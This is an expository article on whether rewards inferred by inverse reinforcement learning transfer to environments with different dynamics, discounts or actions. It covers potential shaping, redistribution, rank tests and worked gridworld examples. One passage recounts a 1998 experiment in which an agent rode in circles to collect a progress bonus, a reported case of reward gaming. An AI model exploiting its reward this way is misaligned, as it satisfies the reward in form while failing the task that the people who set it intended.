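# Transfer of learned rewards to environments with different dynamics or actions

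## What it means to reuse a learned reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. The reward is a number the agent receives at each step, and a reward function is the rule that assigns those numbers. Usually a person writes the rule. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program instead infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, such as recordings of people driving. Engineers can then train a new agent on that reward function, possibly in an environment where nobody has demonstrated any behaviour.

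This last step causes trouble. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a reward learned from one car's demonstrations in one city could train a policy for another car in another city. The second car may be heavier and slower to brake, and the second city may have narrower streets. The driver presumably still wants to arrive soon and avoid collisions. But many reward functions explain the same driving in the first city, and some of them lead to different driving in the second.

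### Environments, policies and rewards

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of an environment and a reward. The environment consists of a set of states, a set of actions available to the agent in each state, and the dynamics. For the car, a state records position, speed and the surrounding traffic, and the actions include steering, braking and accelerating. The dynamics $P(s'\mid s,a)$ give the probability that the next state is $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. They include the effects of tyre grip and other drivers' habits. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. The source environment is where the reward is learned, and the target environment is where an agent will use it.

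A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the total reward it can expect from a given start, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma=0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. The value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is $Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')$, the immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state. An agent compares actions by $Q$, which depends on the dynamics $P$ as well as the reward. So a driver's best action on ice can differ from the best action on dry tarmac even if the driver's reward function is the same.

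Papers differ on whether the reward depends on the state alone, on state and action, or on the next state too. Within a single environment, the next state can always be removed by averaging over it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the averaged reward is equivalent to the original only under the dynamics used to compute the average. Suppose the true reward for driving a car is a penalty for collisions, which depends on the next state. Averaging turns it into a penalty for braking late at a given speed, and the size of that penalty depends on the car's brakes. The same penalty would be too small for a car with worse brakes.

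### Two models of the demonstrator

The idea of inferring goals from behaviour is older than machine learning. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace it to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could recover a cost function from the optimal controls it produces, and to economists of the 1970s who tried to infer utilities from choices. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the problem its modern form. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a later application in which researchers inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight, then used them to train a remotely controlled helicopter to fly advanced manoeuvres. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports that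 a method for inferring travellers' preferences over a network with hundreds of millions of states improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

Learning a reward from demonstrations requires an assumption about how the demonstrator, the person or agent whose behaviour is recorded, gets from a reward to actions. The simplest assumption is strict optimality, meaning that the demonstrator only ever takes a best action. Such behaviour reveals little about the reward, because the record shows a best action in each state but not how much better it is than the alternatives. Cao and colleagues give two degenerate rewards that always fit. One is a constant, under which every policy is equally good. The other rewards whatever action the demonstrator took and gives zero reward for the alternatives.

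The soft-optimal demonstrator takes better actions more often but takes every action sometimes. Formally, this demonstrator maximises discounted reward plus a bonus of $\lambda$ times the entropy of the policy at each step, where entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. The solution is

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(Q(s,a')/\lambda\big)},\qquad V(s)=\lambda\log\sum_{a'}\exp\big(Q(s,a')/\lambda\big)$$

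with $Q$ built from this $V$ as before. Take a driver with two lanes to choose from, one with a $Q$ of 2 and the other with a $Q$ of 1. At $\lambda=1$ the driver picks the better lane about 73% of the time; at $\lambda=10$ it is 52%, nearly a coin toss, and at $\lambda=0.1$ the mistakes all but vanish. Dividing one action's probability by another's and taking logarithms gives

$$Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)}$$

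so an observer who knows $\lambda$ and sees the 73:27 split can work out that the lanes differ by exactly 1. This is why most of the theory assumes soft optimality. The occasional mistakes carry the information. Even so, what comes out is a difference in $Q$, which mixes immediate reward with everything that follows, and the observer still has to pull the two apart.

The model describes people only roughly. Skalse and Abate defend it with the example of a traveller choosing between a direct train and a route with connections that is slightly faster if nothing goes wrong. A perfect planner takes the connections, but someone who knows that they sometimes make mistakes may prefer the direct train, and the entropy bonus captures some of that caution. The same article covers another common model, Boltzmann rationality, which has the same exponential form but uses action values that assume perfect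 behaviour from the next step onwards.

### Why learn a reward at all

If the aim is to reproduce the demonstrator's driving, copying the policy directly is easier. The argument for learning a reward instead goes back to Stuart Russell in 1998. As Arora and Doshi recount it, even a slight change in the environment, such as noisier transitions, can make a learned policy unusable, and there is no straightforward way to revise it. The reward still applies after the change, so an agent can use it to plan again. Ng and Russell call the reward the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

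In economics, Robert Lucas reached much the same conclusion in 1976. He argued that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a model fitted to the old rules will mispredict the effects of a new policy. Cao and colleagues cite this critique as a reason to want people's actual rewards, rather than any reward that merely reproduces their present behaviour. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tax on financial transactions. Predicting how investors would trade under the tax requires knowing their preferences, because records of how they trade without it are not enough.

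There is good recent evidence that copied policies transfer poorly. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy to imitate human drivers in Boston and ran it in a simulation of Singapore, where the road layout differs and traffic keeps to the left. It reached its destination 42% of the time. They then retrained it in a simulator built from Singapore's map, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 each for colliding and for leaving the road. Its success rate rose above 90%, without any recordings of human driving in Singapore.

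The experiment supports the claim that a simple reward can work in two quite different cities if it is right about the task. It doesn't test whether such a reward could be inferred from behaviour, because people wrote this one by hand instead of using an algorithm to infer it from the Boston recordings. The training also penalised departures from the Boston policy, so a good part of the human-like style came from the copied behaviour and not from the reward.

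A learned reward may also fail to transfer. The degenerate reward that gives one point for each action the demonstrator took and nothing for any other fits the Boston data perfectly. In Singapore, its best policy is to do in each situation exactly what the Boston driver did, so it has no advantage over copying the policy directly. Less contrived rewards can fail too. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2017 paper on learning rewards that survive changed dynamics, warns about potential shaping, which alters a reward without changing the best policy in the source environment. A reward altered this way may stop producing optimal behaviour once the dynamics differ. Skalse and Abate conclude more generally that, under each of the standard demonstrator models, the ambiguity is harmless while the learned reward stays in its own environment, but robust transfer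 to a new one cannot be guaranteed. Recent papers state the old argument for transfer carefully. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) write that a reward can transfer "in principle".

### What can differ between source and target

A reward function can be thought of as a table with a row for each state and a column for each action. Some differences between the source and target environments require no change to the table, while others require entries that the source did not provide.

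A change in dynamics is one of the milder changes, and most of the literature is about it. The second car brakes differently, so the same action leads to different places, but the learned reward still assigns a number to each pair of state and action. The same is true when the discount factor changes. A driver in more of a hurry gives the next minute more weight relative to the rest of the journey, and may no longer accept a slow merge now for a faster lane later. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) allows the dynamics, the discount factor and the starting state to change at once. A new starting state can lead to states that the demonstrations don't cover. If every recorded journey began at a depot on the edge of town, a journey that begins in the old centre may pass through streets where nobody saw the demonstrator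 drive, and the learned rewards for those streets are guesses.

Actions can also disappear. The new city might ban right turns on red, or the new vehicle might lack a reverse gear. Lazzati and Metelli treat a more general case in which each action in each state has a cost, separate from the reward, and the policy must keep its expected total cost within a budget. Forbidding an action is the special case where that action costs 1, everything else costs nothing, and the budget is zero. Removing actions deletes entries from the reward table and adds none, but it makes the demonstrator's second-best choices matter a great deal.

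Added actions are harder, because the table has no column for them, just as it has no row for new states. Arora and Doshi suggest that new states might require discarding a policy, while a reward probably only needs extending. That is reasonable when the reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance to the next car, since any new state with those features gets a reward automatically. It is much less reasonable when the learner has set each entry in the table separately. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, a 2022 paper on how far data can determine a reward, concludes that no guarantee is available if the states an agent can reach in the two environments are very different. The learned reward then depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, meaning its built-in preference for some functions over others.

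### Transfer loss

The sensible measure of how badly a transfer has gone is how much true reward the agent gives up. Arora and Doshi explain that comparing the learned reward with the true one entry by entry is a poor guide. Doubling every reward and adding five changes all the numbers but not the best policy, while two rewards that differ in only a few entries can lead to very different behaviour. Counting the states in which the best policies for the two rewards disagree is no better, since a single wrong action at a crucial moment may ruin the whole task.

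Write $r$ for the true reward, $\hat r$ for the learned one and $P'$ for the target dynamics. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that is best for $\hat r$ under $P'$. The transfer loss is

$$L(\hat r;P')=\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}_{P'}(r)\;-\;V^{\hat\pi}_{P'}(r)$$

with both values calculated from the target's starting state and with its discount factor. The learned reward enters only through the policy it selects; the true reward does all the scoring.

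Suppose a commuter always takes the ring road, which takes 20 minutes and has fewer traffic lights than the 30-minute route through the centre. The commuter cares only about time and loses one point per minute, but the algorithm infers that the commuter dislikes traffic lights. In a second city, the ring road again has fewer lights but takes 35 minutes, while the route through the centre takes 25. An agent with the learned reward chooses the ring road, so the transfer loss is 10. In a third city, where the ring road has fewer lights and is also quicker, the loss is zero, although the learned reward is still wrong. The loss therefore depends on both the learned reward and the target environment. Rolland and colleagues observe more generally that predicting behaviour under new dynamics does not require identifying the exact reward.

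Papers adapt the formula in different ways, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call a reward $\varepsilon$-transferable to a set of dynamics if the loss is at most $\varepsilon$ for every member of the set, and Villin and colleagues try to minimise the largest loss across the dynamics available to them. Both include the entropy bonus in the values, so each reward has exactly one best policy. Lazzati and Metelli leave out the entropy bonus and compare only policies that respect the cost budget. Without the bonus, a learned reward may have several best policies with different losses. A constant reward is the extreme case, because every policy is optimal for it.

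Computing the loss requires the true reward, which is rarely known outside test problems that the experimenter designed. Engineers therefore have to assess the loss indirectly. They first work out which rewards fit the source behaviour, then check whether those rewards imply different behaviour in the target, taking particular care if actions have been added or removed. Where the differences matter, they can try to reduce them by assuming a simpler form for the reward or by combining behaviour from several environments, ideally ones chosen for the purpose. Some ambiguity usually remains, so they need a way to choose a policy despite it. Afterwards, they need to check both the learned reward and their assumptions about the demonstrator. Developers of AI assistants face a similar task with reward models, the neural networks that score a language model's answers.

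## Finding which rewards the data cannot tell apart

The feasible set contains every reward function consistent with what the observer has seen. To write it down, the observer needs the demonstrator's policy, the source dynamics and a model of how the demonstrator chooses actions given a reward. Cao and colleagues estimate the policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ as the share of visits to state $s$ on which the demonstrator took action $a$, and the dynamics $P(s'\mid s,a)$ as the share of those occasions on which the next state was $s'$. Both estimates converge if the demonstrator keeps returning to every state and trying every action. The theory assumes that both are known exactly, so more recordings from the same environment cannot remove the ambiguity it describes.

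A convenient way to describe the set of rewards that fit the data is to start from one of them and list every change that preserves the fit. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* applies this method to many kinds of data. The best-known such change is potential shaping, which comes from work on a different problem.

### Potential shaping

An agent rewarded only at the goal may wander for a long time before finding it, so engineers often add small rewards for progress. These can backfire, as in a 1998 experiment quoted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016). Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for cycling towards a goal but did not penalise it for cycling away, so it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point and collected the bonus on every lap.

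Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, with zero for any state that ends the episode. Then pay the agent the discounted potential of the state it enters, minus the potential of the state it leaves:

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Without discounting, the cyclist now loses on the way out whatever reward it gained on the way in, so a full circle earns nothing extra.

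The proof is short. The best achievable action values satisfy

$$Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\Big]$$

Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then add and subtract $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the expectation:

$$Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a')-\Phi(s')\big)\Big]$$

This is the original equation with $r'$ in place of $r$ and $Q^*-\Phi$ in place of $Q^*$. The equation has only one solution, so the action values under the shaped reward are $Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)$. Every action in a given state loses the same amount, so the best action stays the best. As Klassen notes, the value of any other policy shifts in the same way, so nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal. The argument also works for a soft-optimal demonstrator, because its action probabilities depend only on differences in $Q$ within a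 state.

The proof does not depend on the dynamics. Ng and colleagues concluded that shaping preserves the best policy in any environment, and that no other kind of addition is guaranteed to do so without further knowledge of the environment. Rolland and colleagues explain that inflating the reward now and decreasing it in the next period makes no difference to the best policy in the long run. Engineers can therefore use shaping to speed up training, but anyone inferring a reward cannot recover the potential from behaviour.

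### The two-room example

A very small environment shows the damage. From a starting state S, the action "left" leads to room L and "right" to room R. The agent collects the room's reward and the episode ends. The discount factor is 0.9, and the true reward is 1 in L and 0 everywhere else. "Left" is therefore worth $0.9\times1=0.9$ and "right" is worth 0.

Now shape this reward with a potential of $c$ on L and zero elsewhere. Taking "left" in S earns an immediate $0.9c$, for entering L. The reward in L falls to $1-c$, because the agent gives the potential back on leaving. In total "left" is worth

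$$0.9c+0.9(1-c)=0.9$$

for every $c$. "Right" is still worth 0, so a demonstrator would behave identically under all of these rewards, whether strictly optimal or soft-optimal.

Suppose the learner settles on $c=1$, so its table has 0.9 for "left" in S and 0 everywhere else. Suppose the doors are then swapped, so that "left" leads to R and "right" leads to L. The learned reward still favors "left", so the agent goes to R and earns a true reward of 0. Going right would have earned it 0.9, so the transfer loss is 0.9, the largest possible here.

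| Potential $c$ | Learned reward for "left" in S | Learned reward in L | Value of "left" in the source | Value of "left" after the swap | Value of "right" after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (true reward) | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

After the swap, "left" is worth $0.9c$ under the learned reward and "right" is worth $0.9(1-c)$. The agent therefore chooses correctly if $c$ is below one half and wrongly if it is above. Demonstrations in the source environment give no information about whether the learned $c$ is above or below one half.

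Potential shaping is safe under any dynamics when the bonus depends on the state the agent reaches, as it does in the formula of Ng and colleagues. There, the agent gets the $0.9c$ for arriving in L through either door, so after the swap it would get the bonus for going right and would still choose well. But a table with one number per state and action can't store a bonus that depends on the next state. It can store only the expected bonus, $\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, calculated with the source dynamics. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) gives this averaged formula as the form that shaping takes when rewards depend only on state and action. When the doors change places, the table still gives the bonus to "left", which no longer leads to L.

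A change of discount factor can change which action is best even if the bonus is given for actually entering L. Shaping works because a later term, once discounted, exactly cancels the earlier bonus, and a new discount factor breaks this cancellation. Take $c=-2$, so that the reward is $-1.8$ for entering L and 3 for being there. At a discount factor of 0.9, "left" is worth 0.9 as before. At 0.5 it is worth $-1.8+1.5=-0.3$, and the agent goes right. Skalse and Abate use a similar three-state example in their 2024 article and point out that, with a large enough potential, the distortion can outweigh the rest of the reward even if the two discount factors are nearly equal.

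### What soft-optimal behaviour leaves open

Shaping produces many feasible rewards, and Cao and colleagues proved that it produces all of them if the demonstrator is soft-optimal and the reward depends only on state and action.

The formula for the soft-optimal policy can be rearranged to give $Q(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)$, where the entropy weight $\lambda$ is often called the temperature. Substituting the definition of $Q$ and solving for the reward gives

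$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

The observer knows every term on the right-hand side except $v$, the demonstrator's value function. By the theorem, $v$ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. Each choice of $v$ gives exactly one reward under which the observed policy is soft-optimal and $v$ is its value function.

We can check this by substituting the reward into the definition of $Q$. The terms in $v(s')$ cancel, leaving $Q(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)$. Since the probabilities $\pi(a\mid s)$ add up to 1, the soft-optimal formula for the value of a state gives $v(s)$, as it should.

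The feasible set therefore has one free number per state. Cao and colleagues also reach this figure by counting. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward table has $nk$ entries. The policy gives only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. That leaves $n$ unknowns. One of them is harmless if episodes never end, because raising $v$ by the same amount everywhere adds a constant to every reward. If the observer doesn't know $\lambda$, the scale of the reward is also undetermined, since doubling both $\lambda$ and $v$ doubles $r$.

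If we take the feasible reward built from $v_1$ and subtract the one built from $v_2$, the logarithms cancel and leave the averaged shaping formula with potential $\Phi=v_2-v_1$. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* extends the result to Boltzmann-rational demonstrators. Their action probabilities usually differ from those in the earlier case, but the reward is ambiguous in the same way.

In the two-room example with $\lambda=1$, the demonstrator goes left about 71% of the time. The true values are about 1.24 in S, 1 in L and 0 in R, and the formula gives the true reward when we use them. Changing the value of L from 1 to 0 gives the reward with $c=1$, which fails when the doors are swapped. Setting all three values to zero gives a reward of roughly −0.34 for "left", −1.24 for "right" and zero in both rooms. This reward explains the 71:29 split exactly by treating it as a preference for the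 left-hand door, and it also fails after the swap.

Assuming an all-zero $v$ is close to common practice. Cao and colleagues observe that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a popular family of methods, in effect assumes a constant value function. This treats the demonstrator as myopic, acting for immediate reward and ignoring what comes next. The assumption is harmless if the aim is to reproduce the behaviour in the same environment, but it is a poor default for transfer because it assigns to the action itself whatever the demonstrator valued about the state it led to.

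### What strictly optimal behaviour leaves open

Because a strictly optimal demonstrator doesn't reveal how much better the chosen action is, the data supply only inequalities:

$$r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\;\le\;v(s)$$

with equality for the best actions and strict inequality for the rest. Any reward that satisfies these conditions for some $v$ is in the feasible set. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* calls the changes that keep a reward inside this set optimality-preserving transformations and proves that they describe the ambiguity exactly.

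The comparison with the soft-optimal case is easier to see if the inequality becomes an equation:

$$r(s,a)=v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')-g(s,a)$$

Here the gap $g(s,a)$ is the amount by which action $a$ falls short of the best action in state $s$. It is zero for best actions and positive for all others. In the soft-optimal formula, the observer can measure $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which takes the place of $-g(s,a)$. If the demonstrator is strictly optimal, the observer knows only which gaps are zero. The reward then has a free positive number for every action the demonstrator rejects, as well as one free value per state.

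In the two-room example, strictly optimal behaviour shows that "left" beats "right", but not by how much. Room R could hold a reward of 0.99 and the demonstrator would still never go there. More generally, rewards in places the demonstrator could reach but avoids can take almost any value, as long as they don't make the detour worthwhile.

The equality condition implicitly assumes that a demonstrator with several equally good actions sometimes takes each of them. If the demonstrator may settle on one, an untried action could be just as good as the chosen one, which is why the constant reward always fits. Skalse and Abate show that data from such a demonstrator can fail to identify the best policies even in the source environment. If the demonstrator uses every best action, the data identify the best policies there. But except in a trivial environment with one state and two actions, they don't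 always determine how the remaining policies rank. Soft-optimal behaviour does determine the ranking in the source environment. The ranking matters because training algorithms often stop short of the best policy, and a policy that is nearly optimal under one reward may be unacceptable under another with the same best policy.

### When the reward depends on where the action led

So far the learned reward has depended only on the state and action. The obvious fix for the two-room failure is to let it depend on the next state as well, as a collision penalty does. The shaping bonus could then depend on whether the agent actually enters L.

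This creates a second ambiguity. The reward affects an agent's choice of action only through its average over the states the action might lead to. Redistribution over next states raises the reward for some outcomes of an action and lowers it for others, keeping the average the same under the source dynamics, so action values and the resulting behaviour don't change.

Skalse and Abate illustrate this with two rewards. In state $s_1$, action $a_1$ may leave the agent in $s_1$ or take it to $s_2$. The first reward is 1 for staying and 0.5 for moving, while the second is 0.5 for staying and 1 for moving. Both are 0 for all other transitions. If the two outcomes of $a_1$ are equally likely, $a_1$ has an average reward of 0.75 in both cases, and behaviour cannot distinguish the two rewards. If $a_1$ leaves the agent in $s_1$ 80% of the time, the averages become 0.9 and 0.6.

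Even then the two rewards rank all policies the same way. Both give a positive reward for the same action in one state and nothing for any other, so the better policy is always the one that takes that action more often or sooner. Skalse and Abate use the pair to show that two rewards can agree under all dynamics even when they differ by more than potential shaping and a change of scale. The pair is an example of redistribution, but its ambiguity is harmless.

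Skalse and Abate's 2024 article uses a slippery grid to show a harmful case. The agent can press up, down, left or right, and on the slippery surface it moves straight ahead or along either of the two neighbouring diagonals, with equal probability. For example, suppose the first reward gives 3 for a straight step right, −3 for a straight step left and 0 for every other step. The second reverses the values for straight steps, but gives 3 for a diagonal step to the right and −3 for one to the left. Pressing right then averages $(3+0+0)/3=1$ under the first reward and $(-3+3+3)/3=1$ under the second. Pressing left averages −1 under both, and pressing up or down averages 0, so a demonstrator on this surface behaves identically under the two rewards. When the surface dries and every step goes straight, the agent goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

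Redistribution can assign any reward to outcomes that never occur in the source environment, because they have zero weight in the average. In the two-room example, "left" never leads to R before the swap, so a reward with a separate entry for "left, arriving in R" fits the demonstrations equally well whether that entry is 0 or 1,000. Adding the next state to the table therefore doesn't make the reward transfer. The same freedom underlies the theorem that no single source environment can guarantee transfer to different dynamics when rewards may depend on the next state.

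Going back to a reward table over states and actions removes redistribution as a separate problem, because the table has no separate rewards for different outcomes. But shaping must then be averaged over outcomes, which makes it depend on the source dynamics again.

### Comparisons of whole trajectories

Instead of recording what a demonstrator does, an engineer can show people two recorded trajectories, each a full sequence of states and actions, and ask which is better. The usual model assumes that people choose the trajectory with the higher total discounted reward more often, and that they make more mistakes when the totals are close. If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the totals, the probability of preferring the first is

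$$\frac{\exp(\beta G_1)}{\exp(\beta G_1)+\exp(\beta G_2)}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. With enough repeated judgements and a known $\beta$, the observer can recover the exact difference between the totals, much as a soft-optimal demonstrator's choices reveal exact differences in $Q$.

The judges can now detect redistribution, because they see where each action led, but they cannot detect most shaping. When the shaping terms are summed along a trajectory that starts in $s_0$, they cancel in pairs and leave only $-\Phi(s_0)$. Shaping therefore shifts two trajectories from the same start, such as two answers to one prompt, by the same amount and does not affect their comparison. Comparisons between different starting states would reveal any difference in potential between them, so the potential can vary freely only at other states. Rewards for transitions that nobody can reach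 also remain undetermined. In the two-room example, comparing the trajectory through L with the one through R reveals a difference of 0.9, which the soft-optimal demonstrator's behaviour had already shown.

Judging pieces of trajectories is much more informative. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* proves that noisy comparisons of all possible fragments, including single steps and the empty fragment, determine the reward of every transition that can occur in the source. A judge who compares the step in L with the empty fragment reveals $1-c$, which resolves the two-room ambiguity. However, the result relies on strong assumptions about the judges. They must score a fragment only by the reward inside it, ignoring what it leads to, and their mistakes must follow the assumed formula exactly.

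Judges who never err reveal which trajectory is better but not by how much, so their comparisons narrow down the reward less than those of judges who err in a known way. Asking people to choose between gambles over trajectories recovers the relative sizes of these differences but not their overall scale. The results below from *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* assume unlimited data from one source environment, a correct model of the person supplying the data, and rewards that may depend on the next state.

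| Data | What stays open |
|---|---|
| Strictly optimal behaviour, with every best action observed | A free value for each state and a free positive gap for each rejected action; redistribution over next states |
| Soft-optimal behaviour, with $\lambda$ known | Potential shaping; redistribution over next states |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories, with $\beta$ known | Potential shaping with equal potential at all starting states; rewards of unreachable transitions |
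| Choices between gambles over whole trajectories | As for noisy comparisons, plus the scale of the reward |
| Error-free comparisons of whole trajectories | At least as much as for gambles; the exact set is unknown |

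## Testing whether the ambiguity matters in the new environment

If every reward in the feasible set has the same optimal policy in the target, the learner can use any of them with no transfer loss. Rolland and colleagues gave an exact test for this condition. It uses the environments' dynamics and discount factors but not the demonstrators' behaviour, so an engineer who knows the target's dynamics can run it before recording any demonstrations. The test assumes that the demonstrators are soft-optimal, that the reward is a table over states and actions, and that all the environments have the same states and actions.

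### When the remaining rewards agree

Two rewards that explain the same soft-optimal behaviour differ by a potential-shaping term averaged over the source dynamics. They lead to the same soft-optimal policy in the target environment if and only if some potential, not necessarily the same one, produces that difference under the target dynamics. The ambiguity doesn't matter in the target if this condition holds for every pair of rewards that explain the source behaviour.

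The two-room example fails this condition. After the swap, a potential that subtracts $c$ in L must also give "right" $0.9c$ more reward than "left", because "right" now leads to L. The learned table subtracts $c$ in L but gives "left" $0.9c$ more than "right", and no potential produces that combination.

Other changes to the doors are harmless. Suppose that in the source "left" leads to L 90% of the time and "right" leads there 40% of the time, and that in the target the figures are 60% and 10%. The dynamics are quite different, but in both environments "left" raises the chance of reaching L by 50 percentage points. The demonstrator's choice in the source depends on

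$$r(\text{left})-r(\text{right})+0.9\times0.5\times\big(r(L)-r(R)\big)$$

and the best choice in the target depends on exactly the same quantity. Every reward that explains the source behaviour therefore gives the right policy in the target, although the observer still can't tell which reward is the true one.

### The rank test

In larger environments, checking the condition takes some linear algebra. For environment $i$ with $n$ states, let $M_i$ be the matrix with a row for each pair of state and action and a column for each state, such that

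$$(M_i v)(s,a)=v(s)-\gamma_i\sum_{s'}P_i(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

As $v$ varies, $M_i v$ runs through all the averaged shaping terms of that environment. With environments 1 and 2 as sources and environment 3 as the target, Rolland and colleagues prove that transfer is exact if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix}M_1&M_2\end{pmatrix}=\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix}M_1&M_2&0\\M_1&0&M_3\end{pmatrix}-n$$

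The rank of a matrix is its number of independent columns. The matrix on the left has $2n$ columns, and $2n$ minus its rank is the number of independent changes to the reward that count as shaping in both sources, which the two demonstrators cannot rule out. For the larger matrix, $3n$ minus its rank is the number of these changes that would remain if the observer also watched a demonstrator in the target. The equation holds when the two counts are equal. A demonstrator in the target would then reveal nothing new about the reward, because the learner can already predict what the demonstrator would do. If the counts differ, at least one feasible reward leads to a worse policy in the target.

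For a single source, the same reasoning gives the simpler condition that the matrix $(M_1\;\;M_3)$ must have rank $n$. The two environments then have exactly the same shaping terms, as the two pairs of unreliable doors do.

### Two environments where the reward stays unknown

Rolland and colleagues tried the test on a gridworld with wind. The agent moves on a grid of 100 squares, and at each step the wind pushes it one extra square in one of four directions. The state includes the current wind direction, so there are 400 states. The true reward depends on the square and the direction of movement, with penalties of 30 for moving right, 20 for down, 10 for left and none for up.

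The wind is an exogenous variable, meaning one that the agent's actions don't influence. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes such a variable, no number of demonstrators is enough to identify the reward, even up to a constant. For example, a bonus for every step taken in a north wind never affects the agent's choices, because the agent can't bring about a north wind. The bonus won't affect its choices in a target environment either, if the agent can't influence the wind there.

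The results fit this explanation. Each additional demonstrator acted under a different distribution of wind directions and narrowed down the reward, but demonstrators beyond the fourth did not narrow it further. With four demonstrators, the test passed for new wind distributions. A policy trained on the learned reward under an unseen distribution matched the policy trained on the true reward. Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number of demonstrators needed is linked to the number of values the exogenous variable can take.

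Their other example is the Strebulaev-Whited model, a standard model of corporate investment. A firm decides how much to invest, given its capital and an exogenous productivity level that drifts at random. With 20 levels of each, there are again 400 states. The two source environments had random productivity shocks with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04. The combined matrix had rank 552, but identifying the reward up to a constant would have required rank 799, so 247 numbers besides the constant remained free. The test still passed for a third environment with a standard deviation of 0.6, 15 times that of the more volatile source, and the learned reward predicted the firm's behaviour there.

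In both experiments, the researchers calculated the demonstrators' policies from a known reward and known dynamics. The agreement between policies therefore confirms the algebra, and the examples show that an environment can pass the test for an understandable reason. The experiments don't show how well the method works with a limited number of recordings.

The same test applies to changes of discount factor. Suppose two demonstrators act in the same environment, one more patient than the other. Their behaviour is enough to predict a third with any discount factor if one of the actions commutes with all the others, meaning that taking it before or after another action doesn't change where the agent is likely to end up. In a gridworld, going up and then right usually leads to the same square as going right and then up, except at the walls. The windy gridworld passed the test despite the walls,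 so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Without it, though, prediction can fail. Rolland and colleagues give an environment with three states and two actions in which the two sides of the rank equation are 4 and 5, so both demonstrators leave undetermined one free number that affects the third's behaviour.

### Why a single source gives no general guarantee

Skalse and Abate seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that behaviour in one source environment cannot guarantee the right policy under any other dynamics. The theorem covers strictly optimal, soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, and applies even if the dynamics differ in only one state.

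The cause is redistribution over next states. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. Redistribution can add 1,000 to the reward for reaching A and subtract 1,000 from the reward for reaching B without changing the action's average reward. But if the probability of reaching A is 51% in the target environment, the average rises by 20, and if it is 49%, the average falls by 20. When the true rewards are around 1, either shift is large enough to determine what the agent does.

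In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate pointed out that the impossibility result concerns *exactly* the same best policies, and supposed that nearly identical environments would give similar ones. Their 2024 article shows that this isn't guaranteed. It measures how differently two rewards rank policies on a scale from 0 to 1, and this distance bounds the worst-case loss from following one reward when the other is true. If the target's dynamics differ even slightly from the source's, rewards in the feasible set can be 1 apart, the maximum distance.

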